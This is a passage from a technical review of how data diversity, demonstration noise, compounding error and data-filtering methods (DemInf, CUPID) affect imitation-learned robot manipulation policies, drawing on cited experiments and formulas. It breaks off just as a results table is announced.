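Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *EgoVerse* with egocentric recordings of people folding clothes. They trained on 1 to 16 scenes with several amounts of data and tested on unseen scenes. Once each scene had a moderate amount of data, more recordings from the same scenes helped less and less, while new scenes kept lowering the error. They measured only the error in predicting people's motions, which can be a poor guide to how a robot will perform.

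Some kinds of variety improve performance slowly. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), raising the number of static training environments from 100 to 10,000 increased success under changed camera angles from 0.27 to 0.43. The exponent is about 0.05, lower than the one for GO-1's demonstrations. Showing each state with 20 visual changes instead of 5 raised success from 0.38 to 0.48, a larger gain than the environment results would predict for a fourfold increase. The paper suggests that camera angle may need more varied data than lighting or clutter.

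### Variety in pretraining data

Lin and Wu trained policies for single tasks. Shi and colleagues asked whether variety also matters in pretraining. They drew three samples from AgiBot World, each containing 10% of its roughly one million demonstrations:

- all the data from a random tenth of the scenarios, such as a particular kitchen counter;
- a tenth of the tasks, which the researchers picked by hand for their relevance to the final tests;
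- a tenth of the recordings of every task.

They pretrained GO-1 on each sample, post-trained it on the same recordings of the same four tasks, and tested it on a robot.

| Pretraining data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| 10%, a few scenarios | 0.33 |
| 10%, a few relevant tasks | 0.36 |
| 10%, every task thinly | 0.46 |
| 25%, every task | 0.53 |
| All | 0.58 |

Pretraining on about 100,000 demonstrations spread over every task scored 0.13 higher than pretraining on the same number from a few scenarios. Using all 1 million demonstrations added another 0.12. With standard errors of around 0.04, these gains are too close to rank, but the first required no extra recordings. Compared with no pretraining, the few-scenario sample raised the score by 0.05 and the all-task sample raised it by 0.18, so more than two-thirds of the all-task sample's benefit came from spreading the demonstrations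 over every task.

Surprisingly, the hand-picked sample scored 0.10 lower than the thin sample, even though more of its episodes (71% against 59%) involved skills that the tests required, such as picking, pouring and folding. A developer who wants a robot to make sandwiches might therefore do better to pretrain it on a wide range of chores than mainly on handling food, provided the robot practises making sandwiches afterwards.

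Shi and colleagues go further and argue that varied scenes matter more than varied skills. When they added visual distractions, the thin sample beat the few-scenarios sample by 0.13 and the relevant-tasks sample by 0.09. With new objects and surroundings, the margins were 0.13 and 0.08. They report that these differences are statistically significant. But the samples do not fully separate scenes from skills, because taking a tenth of the scenarios probably also removes some tasks. They also describe only one sample of each kind, so another random tenth of the scenarios might have scored differently.

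### One robot or many

Robot datasets can also vary in embodiment. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection, pools about 2.4 million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot, partly because a policy trained on many bodies may adapt better to a new one. Shi and colleagues tested this with two copies of RDT, a model designed for training on mixed robots. They pretrained one copy on AgiBot World, which contains a single type of robot. The other was a published copy that other researchers had pretrained on Open X-Embodiment. They then fine-tuned both for three other robots, two simulated and one real.

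The mixed collection already included the test robots, which should have given it an advantage. On a simulated arm, the mixed-robot model was slightly ahead of the single-robot model with 125 new demonstrations per task, level with it at 250, and behind with more. On the real robot, with 100 demonstrations per task, the single-robot model averaged 0.43 against 0.38 and did better on four of five tasks, but it was clearly worse at folding shorts, where it scored 0.48 against the mixed-robot model's 0.65.

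The 0.05 difference in averages is about the size of its standard error, so "about as well" is the safest reading. The datasets also differ in more than the number of robots. Open X-Embodiment combines datasets that different laboratories made in different ways, whereas AgiBot collected its data to one standard, with trained operators and a fixed set of cameras. This consistency may have made up for the lack of variety. Shi and colleagues, some of whom work for AgiBot, claim that mixed-robot data is not essential, not that data from one robot is always better.

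A simulation study of walking seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), researchers generated 1,012 robot bodies with two, four or six legs and varying proportions, knees and joint limits. They trained a separate expert policy for each body by reinforcement learning, which took about five days on 160 graphics processors. They then trained one policy to copy the experts for up to 817 of the bodies and tested it on held-out bodies.

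Training on more robot bodies improved performance, and the gain depended on how hard the robot was to control. Four- and six-legged robots stopped improving at around 100 training bodies, while humanoids kept improving. To separate variety from volume, the researchers also trained the policy on increasing amounts of data from only 5% of the training bodies, about 40. Performance was close to its peak at four times the original amount of data, and it stayed well below what new bodies achieved. The policy trained on all 817 bodies could also make two real robots walk that it had never controlled, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and, less well, a Unitree H1 humanoid.

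Both results can be right because the tests differ. Shi and colleagues trained each model on the new robot before testing it, and robot arms with different joints can often move a gripper along the same path. The walking policy had to control an unfamiliar body without training on it first, and a robot's gait depends heavily on its legs. A company that will post-train on its own robot therefore has less reason to pay for data from 20 other robots than a company that wants a policy to work on any robot without further training. The walking study covers only flat ground, and simulated bodies cost far less than real ones.

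### Which variation to pay for next

A team that wants varied data still has to decide what to vary. It could change the lighting, table height, camera position or clutter, and each change takes effort. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) estimate which change would raise success most.

They begin with a dataset in which each demonstration changes at most one factor from a standard setup. To draw the curve for lighting, they remove all the lighting demonstrations, add them back in steps, train a policy at each step and measure its success in the target conditions. They fit a power law to the results:

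$$\hat{\Phi}(n) = 1 - a\,(n + m)^{b}$$

where $n$ is the number of lighting demonstrations, $m$ is the number of all the others, and $a > 0$ and $b < 0$ are fitted constants. If the dataset already has $n_0$ lighting demonstrations and the team can afford $K$ more, the expected gain per demonstration is

$$P = \frac{\hat{\Phi}(n_0 + K) - \hat{\Phi}(n_0)}{K}$$

They repeat this for each factor and compare the values of $P$. Suppose 100 more demonstrations with new lighting are expected to raise success from 50% to 62%, and 100 more with new camera positions from 50% to 53%. One rule is to spend the whole budget on lighting. Another is to divide it in proportion to the gains, with 80 demonstrations for lighting and 20 for camera positions.

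Fitting a separate curve for each factor requires many policies, so the team usually pairs the factors, which takes 12 policies for five factors. They compared their method with collecting equal amounts of data for every factor, collecting data only for the factor where the current policy does worst, and Re-Mix, which uses an optimisation method to weight the factors. The table gives average success rates over five simulated tasks.

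| How the team spent the budget | 20 extra demonstrations | 100 extra demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Factored scaling curves | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Worst factor first | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equal amounts | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| Re-Mix | 45.0% | 47.2% |

Zha and colleagues report gains of up to 26 percentage points over the alternatives on a real robot. They used about 15 rollouts per policy, so each success rate has a margin of error of about 25 points. Their simulated comparison, with around 4,000 trials per policy, is much more precise. The most encouraging real-robot result is for putting a mouse in a drawer, where a curve fitted to results from up to 60 demonstrations of varied lighting and table texture closely predicted the success rates with 80 and 160 demonstrations.

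Zha and colleagues also found gaps in $\pi_0$'s pretraining. New lighting, textures and camera positions improved the model most, while more variation in the positions of objects and of the robot added little. They conclude that the existing demonstrations already covered positions well enough.

Concentrating all new demonstrations on one pair of factors can work worse than spreading them out when all the factors matter about equally. On a simulated pick-and-place task, dividing 20 demonstrations across all the factors gave 67.5% success, against 62.0% for concentrating them. The method also requires a lot of testing, since running 12 policies for 15 rollouts each takes 180 rollouts before the team collects anything new. To avoid this, Zha and colleagues tried replacing success rates with a measure that needs photographs but no rollouts: how closely the policy's internal representation of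 each new starting image matches that of the nearest training image. In three simulated tasks, this measure guided collection better than real success rates on one and worse on two. With either measure, forecasts become less reliable as the number of new demonstrations grows, and the method can only choose among factors that someone has listed.

### When variety stops helping

These studies all vary the situations a robot faces. A dataset can also vary what the demonstrator does in the same situation, such as reaching for a cube from the left in one recording and from above in the next. *Geometric Entropy* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this variety helps only up to a point.

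They measured how much the shapes of a robot's approach paths differ, after removing differences due to where the target was and how far the arm had to travel. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the paths along each independent direction of shape, and $p_j$ is that direction's share of the total, their measure is

$$H_G = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j + \ln \sum_j \lambda_j$$

The first term grows when the paths differ in many independent ways, and the second grows when they differ by a lot. In simulation, Luo and colleagues controlled this variety by making the arm pass through a point on a circle above the target, and they increased it by widening the circle.

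For policies that learned from scratch, success rose and then fell as the demonstrated paths became more varied. When the paths were very uniform, the robot could not recover from starting slightly off course. When they were very different, the same camera image could call for several incompatible movements, and the policy sometimes picked the wrong one or a blend of two, even though diffusion policies, like flow matching, can represent several alternatives. The best level of variety dropped as the number of demonstrations grew. For $\pi_{0.5}$, which already had extensive pretraining, more varied paths in the fine-tuning data lowered success almost throughout.

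A similar pattern appeared on a real arm, with 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety. Success at stacking cubes peaked at a moderate level, while success at opening a drawer and putting a toy in a basket fell as variety increased. This supports the earlier advice to use varied recordings for pretraining and consistent ones for post-training. It also explains how "more diversity" can be good advice about rooms but bad advice about technique. Shi and colleagues likewise found that differences between demonstrators can hurt a policy.

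However, Sirigiri, de Lara and Agia (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, got higher success rates from the most varied subset of a fixed set of demonstrations than from random subsets. Their measure covers images as well as movements, so a high score can reflect more varied scenes rather than more varied movement. Their result is also compatible with the finding that varied movement can be a problem, if the random subsets had less than the best level of variety.

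Varied data can also fail because the robot has too little in common with it. Punamiya and colleagues added egocentric human recordings from many places to a fixed set of 150 to 300 robot demonstrations per task. Neither eight hours of these varied recordings nor human recordings matched to the robot's setup brought a significant gain on their own. With two hours of matched recordings to link the varied data to the robot's, the varied data helped, and eight hours of it helped more than two. But one of the three robots got worse at packing groceries, possibly because its build forced it to move differently from people.

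Finally, many robots will never leave the place where they trained. A robot that inserts pegs on an assembly line has to be precise, and variety may make that harder. In *The Curse of Precision*, a Tsinghua University team trained simulated robots on peg insertion with different clearances between peg and hole. They found that the number of demonstrations $N$ needed for a given success rate follows

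$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

where $P$ is the clearance, $c$ is the tightest clearance the system can approach, and $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants. With logarithms to base 2, which match the team's other fits, a 70% success rate takes about 700 demonstrations at 10 mm of clearance, 9,000 at 5 mm and 100,000 at 4 mm. The larger figures are extrapolations. As the clearance approaches $c$, which was 2.35 mm in the standard setup, no realistic amount of data is enough.

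When the team varied only the objects' starting positions, keeping their sizes, their orientations and the hole's position fixed, $c$ fell to 1.00 mm. Part of that improvement came from the easier task, since the robot had less variation to handle. A factory can simplify the task in the same way by fixing the part and the hole in place, but a household robot has to cope with the variation.

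## What makes robot data noisy, and what noise does to a policy

A varied dataset can still be poor. A demonstrator may fold a shirt successfully while the computer logs the wrong joint angles, or may hesitate in a way that nobody wants a robot to copy. Roboticists call such faults *noise*, because they pair what the robot senses with an action it should not take in that situation. Random errors partly cancel as the dataset grows, but systematic errors are the same every time, so more recordings only repeat them. Whether more data can make up for poor quality depends largely on which kind of error the dataset contains.

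### Faulty sensors, clocks and motion estimates

*AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov et al., 2026) lists faults found while recording over 80,000 hours with 56 mobile robots at eight sites. Wireless links dropped camera frames, so the team moved recording onto storage attached to each robot. The gripper signal was noisy, so they reduced it to open or closed. Some written instructions did not match the motion that followed. On some robots, the encoders that measure joint angles were off by a constant amount, and policies drifted slowly until the team corrected each robot separately. *CogACT2* reports that its combined datasets needed repairs before pretraining because they contained mislabelled cameras, corrupted frames, missing joint readings and inconsistent coordinate systems.

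Timing errors are harder to spot because each stream looks normal on its own. If the images lag 100 milliseconds behind the joint log while the hand moves at half a metre a second, every image shows the hand 5 cm from where the log places it. For *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026), reviewers checked recordings frame by frame and rejected any in which the robot responded 300 milliseconds or more after the operator's command. At $\pi_0$'s top rate, a robot executes 15 actions in 300 milliseconds.

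In data from videos of people, errors in the estimated hand motion replace sensor errors. In *Object-centric 3D Motion Field for Robot Learning from Human Videos* (2025), the most common failure on precise tasks was a slight misalignment of the object. The researchers suspect that their camera calibration was off by 1 to 2 mm, though they could not rule out other causes. Such an error hardly matters for picking up a shirt but can ruin an insertion. EgoScale's loss fell steadily as its data grew to 20,000 hours, even though its hand motions were also estimates.

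### Failures, hesitation and detours

Operators also introduce faults. According to research reviewed in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), novices move more slowly and make more errors than experts, and poor depth perception and awkward camera views lead them to overcorrect, miss grasps and stall. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a dataset of two-armed robots, also lists fatigue, distraction and inconsistent habits as causes. The project rotated operators' shifts and had staff check the videos for twelve kinds of fault.

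Failed attempts are the easiest fault to recognise, and some developers deliberately keep them in the training data. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training the policy with a rating of how good each episode or action was, so that it can learn from failures without imitating them.

Hesitation is harder to deal with because the recording still ends in success. The equipment often causes it. Maniformer's manipulation team measured this in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), using a simulated task of steering an arm to a 2 cm target. Operators took about 13 seconds on average, and 26 seconds when the team added 200 milliseconds of delay. With a delayed view, operators overshoot, wait and correct. Controls that force operators to move the robot one body part at a time have a similar effect. Picking an item off the floor and putting it on a table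 behind the robot took 35.7 seconds when operators used hand controllers for everything, and 16.7 seconds when a headset steered the base and head and software positioned the waist.

To test whether a policy learns these extra movements, Maniformer then trained four copies of $\pi_{0.5}$, each on 100 demonstrations of moving a block with the right arm and then the left. Three of the sets had demonstrations with pauses and detours in place of some of the clean ones.

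| Share of demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the demonstrations | 0.83 m | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 1.04 m |
| Wrist path of the trained policy | 0.94 m | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 1.13 m |
| Time the policy took | 25.3 s | 28.6 s | 29.5 s | 32.6 s |

The policies reproduced only about 45% of the increase in jerkiness but about 90% of the extra distance. At the highest share, the robot took 29% longer to finish. The team tested one task and one type of policy, so the percentages may not carry over to others, but the path lengthened with each increase in the share. A developer who checks only success rates, or who accepts every recording that ends in success, could miss the problem.

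Demonstrators also differ in speed and technique. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) points out that pooling several people's recordings produces a more complicated mixture of actions, which is harder to learn even if each person is consistent. The paper cites DROID, the dataset recorded by several institutions. The developers of OpenVLA sharply reduced DROID's weight in training because it hurt their model. Nobody has established why, though one hypothesis is that loosely supervised operators produced too broad a mixture.

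### Actions that the cameras cannot explain

An operator standing beside the robot can see things its cameras cannot. If she moves the robot's arm around a box to reach a cup that only she can see, the recording shows the arm moving for no visible reason.

Hejna and colleagues express the problem with an inequality from information theory:

$$H(A \mid S) \ge I(A; Z \mid S)$$

Here $S$ is what the policy senses, $A$ is the action and $Z$ is whatever only the operator knows. The left side is how unpredictable the action remains once the policy has seen $S$. The right side is how much $Z$ would reveal about the action. If an object hidden from the policy is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the operator always uses the nearer hand, $Z$ reveals one bit about the action, and the policy can only guess which hand to use.

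Maniformer tests what happens when operators know something the robot cannot see. A block was placed outside the robot's initial view, and the task was to pick it up with the nearer hand. When operators could see the block directly, they reached straight for it, and the policy trained on their recordings chose the correct hand in 50% of 30 trials. When operators saw only what the robot's cameras showed but knew in advance where the block was, the policy chose correctly 53% of the time. When operators made the robot lean over and look before choosing a hand, the policy chose correctly every time. It completed the whole task in 60% of trials, compared with 33% and 40% for the first two policies. More recordings of the first two kinds would not have helped, because the block was not in the robot's view when the operator chose a hand.

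### How small errors compound

A policy that copies almost perfectly can still fail, because each action affects what it sees next. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that it takes a wrong action in a situation like those in its training data. A wrong action can lead to a situation that no demonstration contains. The pessimistic assumption is that the robot never recovers, so a first mistake at step $t$ of a task with $H$ steps spoils that step and all the later ones. The expected number of spoiled steps is

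$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \approx \frac{\epsilon H^2}{2}$$

where the approximation holds when $\epsilon H$ is small. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this argument to explain why errors grow with the square of the task's length. With one wrong action in 1,000, a 500-step task (ten seconds at 50 actions a second) loses about 107 steps on average. A 1,000-step task loses about 368, so doubling the length more than triples the damage. Noise that raises $\epsilon$ to 0.002 increases the loss on the shorter task to 184 steps.

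Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The policy runs, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reaches, and the developer retrains it on the old and new examples together. If the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps, the total error grows roughly in proportion to the task's length. Supervisors apply the same idea when they record corrections on deployed robots.

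Continuous movement makes the problem worse. A language model can pick exactly the right word, but a predicted joint angle is always slightly off. If each step enlarged a deviation by 2%, 1 mm would become 7 mm after 100 steps and 5 cm after 200. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such exponential growth can happen even when the expert is smooth and consistent and the machine is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two machines that look the same in the recordings, but a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it would not reproduce what the expert did. The theorem covers policies that give one action for each state and change it smoothly between states. It describes a worst case, so it does not show that ordinary robots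 behave this way.

Predicting actions in chunks reduces the growth of error. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared worst cases for smooth, predictable machines. Over $H$ steps, the error of a policy that picks each action from the current state can grow by a factor of $2^H$. For a policy that executes chunks of $k$ actions, the limit is about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. Over 100 steps, that is about $10^{30}$ for single actions, 26 billion for chunks of 10 and 2,601 for chunks of 50. A delayed policy, which acts on the observation from $k$ steps ago, has the same limit because the robot had drifted less at that point. On 90 simulated tasks, single-action policies succeeded 69% of the time, chunked policies 89% and delayed policies 94%. On four harder tasks, the delayed policies did worse than the chunked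 ones, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to chunked policies learning many different delays at once.

They also found that the demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, partly because people hesitate. In recordings of opening a drawer, people stopped for several steps at the handle before pulling. The images during the pause look the same, so a policy that sees only the current image cannot tell whether to wait or pull. A policy that predicts a chunk of several actions at once can learn the whole pause.

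Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids the worst compounding of errors when the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. Recordings polished until they are all alike would lack that spread. But Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) found in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that covering more situations often makes the demonstrated actions less consistent. They also found that randomness in how the scene responds helps only until the recordings become too thinly spread.

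### When volume can replace quality

A simple regression shows which errors volume can remove. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters learns from $n$ examples whose recorded actions scatter randomly around the correct ones with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that every recorded action is off by the same amount $b$. The squared error of the model's predictions is then about

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n} + b^2$$

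With 100 parameters, a variance of 1 and 10,000 examples, the random part is 0.01. If $b$ is 0.2, the bias adds 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Collecting ten times as much data reduces the total only to 0.041, while removing the bias reduces it to 0.01 with no new data. 2,000 unbiased examples would match the 10,000 biased ones, and about 2,500 would match a million biased ones.

Halving the variance of random error has the same effect as doubling the number of examples, so a company can choose whichever is cheaper. If recording is cheap and careful operators are expensive, it should tolerate some sloppiness.

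Bias in a small part of the data does little harm. If a share $s$ of the examples is off by $b$, and nothing distinguishes them from the others, the model's predictions are off by $sb$ and the floor is $s^2b^2$. With 20% of the examples affected, the floor is 0.0016, compared with 0.04 when all of them are. The detour experiment roughly fits this, since the policy's path lengthened about in proportion to the share of contaminated demonstrations.

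Many faults combine systematic and random error. An encoder offset is constant for one robot but may differ between robots. Collecting another 1,000 hours on the same robot would repeat the offset, but spreading those hours over 50 robots might average much of it out if the offsets have no common direction.

### Where the regression misleads

Fixed offsets in joint readings can severely degrade a robot policy even when they average to zero. The Maniformer team trained $\pi_{0.5}$ to take a test tube from a rack with one arm, pass it to the other and insert it in a second rack. They added fixed offsets to the joint readings in some recordings and measured success in the part of the task that requires precision.

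| Joint readings in the 100 training recordings | Success in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| All correct | 63.3% |
| 25 correct, 75 off in an overall direction | 66.7% |
| All off, in directions that cancel on average | 20.0% |
| All off, in an overall direction | 26.7% |

The regression formula covers errors in the actions the model predicts, but these errors are in the policy's sensor inputs. Input errors do not average out, even in a simple regression. If an input has variance 1 and its sensor adds random noise with variance 0.25, the fitted slope settles at 80% of the true slope, however many examples there are.

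In the second row, a quarter of the recordings had joint readings that matched the working robot's, and that was enough to make the other three-quarters harmless. The team thinks the conflicting joint readings led the policy to rely more on its cameras. The working robot's calibration mattered more than the recordings'. When its joint readings were off relative to those of the robot that collected the data, all 30 trials failed.

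The regression also assumes that the model outputs an average, which makes random errors cancel. A policy trained with flow matching need not average, so it can reproduce an operator's slip. It is unclear how often this happens, though Lazzati and colleagues found that their diffusion policies rarely produced several distinct alternatives. Compounding adds to the problem, because a squared error that looks negligible on average may come entirely from the grasp.

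Other differences favour larger datasets. A large network may identify which robot or laboratory a recording came from and learn a separate correction for each. Some developers help by adding a learned tag for each dataset, as *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes. A bias that the network can trace to its source no longer limits how far more data can reduce error.

Broad, noisy data can also help in pretraining, because a policy can learn precision later, in post-training. Recordings with hand positions that are 2 cm off still show what cups look like and which way people reach for them, and a small set of accurate demonstrations can then correct the 2 cm error. According to the same survey, tests that removed parts of $\pi_{0.5}$'s training data found that recordings from other robots and places were important for working in unfamiliar homes. The floor $b^2$ therefore applies most strictly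 to the last data a policy trains on. But noisy pretraining data can do damage, as DROID did to OpenVLA.

### Evening out the demonstrators' speeds

Two people may move a slice of bread along the same path, one twice as fast as the other. A policy predicts a fixed number of actions at a time, called a chunk, so the faster person's chunk covers the whole path while the slower person's covers half. The policy is then trained to predict two different chunks from the same image, although both people followed the same path.

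The team trained a small model to predict, from the camera images, how fast demonstrators typically move at each point in a task. Playing every recording at one speed would not work, because inserting a plug requires slowing down at the end. Stretching all recordings of a task to the same length fails too, since people speed up and slow down in different places. For each training example, the software takes a stretch of the recording between half and one and a half times the usual length, chosen so that the distance covered matches the predicted speed. It then resamples that stretch to the standard number of actions, leaving differences in route unchanged.

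They tested this with GO-1, pretrained on a tenth of the demonstrations of every AgiBot World task and scored on the same four tasks as before. The average score was 0.46 without the correction, 0.49 with it in pretraining only, 0.50 in post-training only and 0.53 in both. GO-1 had also scored 0.53 without the correction when it was pretrained on 250,000 demonstrations instead of 100,000, so using the correction in both stages raised the score as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data. This comparison is approximate because the standard errors are 0.03 to 0.04, though Shi and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant.

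The correction also reduced the need for post-training data. On wiping a table and making a sandwich, 60 corrected demonstrations beat 120 uncorrected ones. On the sandwich task, the gap to a perfect score shrank at almost the same rate with and without the correction (exponents of 0.38 and 0.36), so the benefit stayed about the same as data grew. On the table task, the correction raised the exponent from 0.67 to 1.01, so each additional demonstration also became more useful.

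The method doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill, and the robot needs an accurate controller to follow the altered motion. It also leaves in meaningless pauses and other bad habits.

### The precision limit

In some tasks, the quality of the demonstrations determines whether more of them can help. *The Curse of Precision* shows this through the limit $c$, the tightest clearance a system can approach. The Tsinghua University team measured $c$ on three simulated robot-arm tasks: pushing a square peg into a hole with 4 to 10 mm of clearance, stacking slender blocks with half-widths of 4 to 10 mm, and rolling a ball through a target with a radius of 35 to 200 mm. The demonstrations for the first two tasks came from programs with access to every object's exact position, and those for the third came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The dataset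 contains only successes, and no faulty sensors or tired operators were involved in producing it.

At each clearance, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. For the peg, the exponent was 0.72 at 10 mm and 0.19 at 4 mm, so halving the failure rate takes about 2.6 times as much data at 10 mm and about 38 times as much at 4 mm. The team used these curves to estimate how many demonstrations $N$ each clearance $P$ would need for success rates of 50%, 70% and 90%. They then chose the $c$ that best fit the precision law, $\log_2 N = m/(P-c) + n$, to all three success rates together. This limit was 2.35 mm for the peg, 2.75 mm for the blocks and 20.3 mm for the ball, which followed the law only with a larger network.

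The fits are close, with $R^2$ of at least 0.968, but they are weaker evidence than that suggests. Each line is fitted to only five points, one per peg clearance, and those points come from other fitted lines, often extended far beyond the roughly 200 to 2,000 demonstrations used in training. The team trained one policy per setting and averaged the three best success rates it reached during training, which slightly inflates the results.

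They then changed one part of the peg task at a time.

| Setup | Limit $c$ |
|---|---|
| Cautious demonstrator, two cameras, everything varied | 2.35 mm |
| Direct demonstrator | 1.27 mm |
| No camera on the wrist | 3.85 mm |
| Only the objects' positions varied | 1.00 mm |

The cautious program made two extra alignment moves at the mouth of the hole before pushing the peg in, and it succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm of clearance. But its recordings contain nearly identical images of a peg at the entrance, some followed by another adjustment and others by the final push. The direct program tried to push the peg in immediately and succeeded only about half the time. The team kept only its successes, and the policy trained on them had a limit almost half as large. The direct program's recordings were better training data because they were less ambiguous.

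The saving could be large near the limit. The team reports only $c$ for the direct program, but if $m$ and $n$ stayed the same, 70% success at 4 mm would take about 8,000 demonstrations instead of 100,000. At 5 mm it would take 3,000 instead of 9,000, or about 6,000 attempts including failures. At 10 mm the number would fall only from about 730 to 610, so recording cleaner demonstrations would hardly be worth the trouble.

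Removing the wrist camera raised the limit to 3.85 mm, because the remaining camera shows the gap around the peg less clearly. This is a milder form of the hidden-block problem, and the remedy is also to record what the decision depends on. The experiments all used behaviour cloning in simulation, and a human operator told to push straight in might introduce faults that a program does not. The team suggests that developers could instead automatically extract the unambiguous demonstrations from large, imperfect datasets.

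## Choosing and filtering training data

Developers can remove some of these faults before training if they can tell which recordings have them. Success labels miss hesitant and ambiguous recordings, and watching every recording is slow. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score recordings automatically, so that developers can keep only the best.

### Scoring predictability

DemInf, which Hejna and colleagues published in 2025, needs only the recordings. It scores demonstrations by *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another:

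$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

Here $H(A)$ is how varied the actions are across the dataset, and $H(A \mid S)$ is, as before, how unpredictable they remain given the situation $S$. Suppose a cube is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If demonstrators always reach with the nearer hand, $H(A)$ is one bit and $H(A \mid S)$ is zero, so the mutual information is one bit. If they choose a hand at random, the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if they always use the right hand, which is perfectly predictable but teaches the policy to ignore where the cube is.

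To estimate this from a few hundred demonstrations, the method first trains small networks that compress each situation and each chunk of actions into a short list of numbers. For every recorded moment, it then finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest other moment, where two moments are close only if both their situations and their actions are close. It counts how many moments have a situation within that distance ($n_s$) and how many have an action within it ($n_a$). Leaving out constants, the moment's score is

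$$-\psi(n_s + 1) - \psi(n_a + 1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. When similar situations go with similar actions, the nearest neighbours are close and both counts are small. When the actions scatter, the search has to reach further and takes in many more moments. Counts of 5 and 5 give a score of −3.4, while counts of 50 and 20 give −6.9.

A demonstration's score is the average of the scores of its moments. Hejna and colleagues do not discard individual moments, because the hardest ones to predict are often essential. In good demonstrations of fitting a nut over a peg, for example, the score was lowest during the grasp, because the exact instant when the gripper closes is hard to predict.

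DemInf takes few resources to run because it needs no trained policy or rollouts. But it assumes that all demonstrations succeed and show the same task. It also gives pauses high scores because a stationary robot is very predictable, so Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses first.

Hejna and colleagues tested their filtering method, DemInf, on robomimic with 100 demonstrations from each of three operators per task. On moving a can, policies trained on the filtered demonstrations beat those trained on all 300 by over 10%. On the nut task, DemInf was the only method that beat training on all the data. They also removed half of the demonstrations from four real-robot datasets of 40 to 80 demonstrations each. Policies trained on the filtered half beat those trained on a random half on all four tasks, and beat those trained on the full dataset on three. On the fourth, putting a pen in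 a cup, training on all 60 demonstrations worked slightly better, even though half of them were deliberately bad. Hejna and colleagues suspect that, because this task was harder, the policy needed the extra demonstrations to learn what the scene looks like. They ran only 10 or 15 trials per policy, so small differences mean little.

### Tracing rollouts back to demonstrations

A demonstration can be smooth and predictable and still teach a strategy that fails. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate directly how much each demonstration changes the policy's success. The obvious way to find out is to remove one demonstration, retrain and test again, but 300 demonstrations would require 300 training runs and many thousands of rollouts. They use an *influence function* instead, which estimates from a single trained policy what would happen if one demonstration counted slightly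 more in training:

$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla J^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\xi)$$

$J$ is the policy's expected result, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and $\ell(\xi)$ is the training loss on demonstration $\xi$. The gradient $\nabla$ is the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest, and the matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. Giving $\xi$ slightly more weight would move the parameters in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\xi)$. Multiplying this by $\nabla J$ gives how much the move would raise $J$, and therefore the success rate.

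Nobody can compute $\nabla J$ directly, because it depends on the physics of the world. Agia and colleagues run the policy $m$ times and use

$$\Psi(\xi) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau} \frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\ \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the result of rollout $\tau$, $T$ is its length, and $\Psi_a$ estimates how much the recorded action $a$ in situation $s$ made the policy more likely to take action $a'$ in situation $s'$. A demonstration's score rises with every action it encouraged in a successful rollout and falls with every action it encouraged in a failed one. A developer can then drop the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add those with the highest scores from a new batch.

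The method needs 100 rollouts in simulation or 25 on a real robot, plus about as much computation as training the policy. The ranking settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder two-arm task. The mathematics assumes that training has reached a well-defined minimum of the loss. It also assumes that the effects of separate demonstrations add up, so it doesn't account for the redundancy of near-identical demonstrations. The exact probability of an action is hard to compute for diffusion policies, so Agia and colleagues substitute the squared size of the network's output, which earlier work had found to track real changes better than the training loss does.

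They compared several methods on three real tasks, each designed so that something different was wrong with the data:

- tying a rope in a figure of eight, with 160 demonstrations at four levels of quality;
- tucking a box under a shelf, with 80 demonstrations that slide the box and 40 that first pick it up and move it;
- pulling a book from a shelf, with 120 demonstrations in which a white background usually goes with a horizontal pull.

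In the box test, a hidden change in the box's weight distribution meant that sliding no longer worked. In the book test, the background was white and another book lay on top of the target, so a horizontal pull made the top book fall. The table gives success rates over 25 rollouts each.

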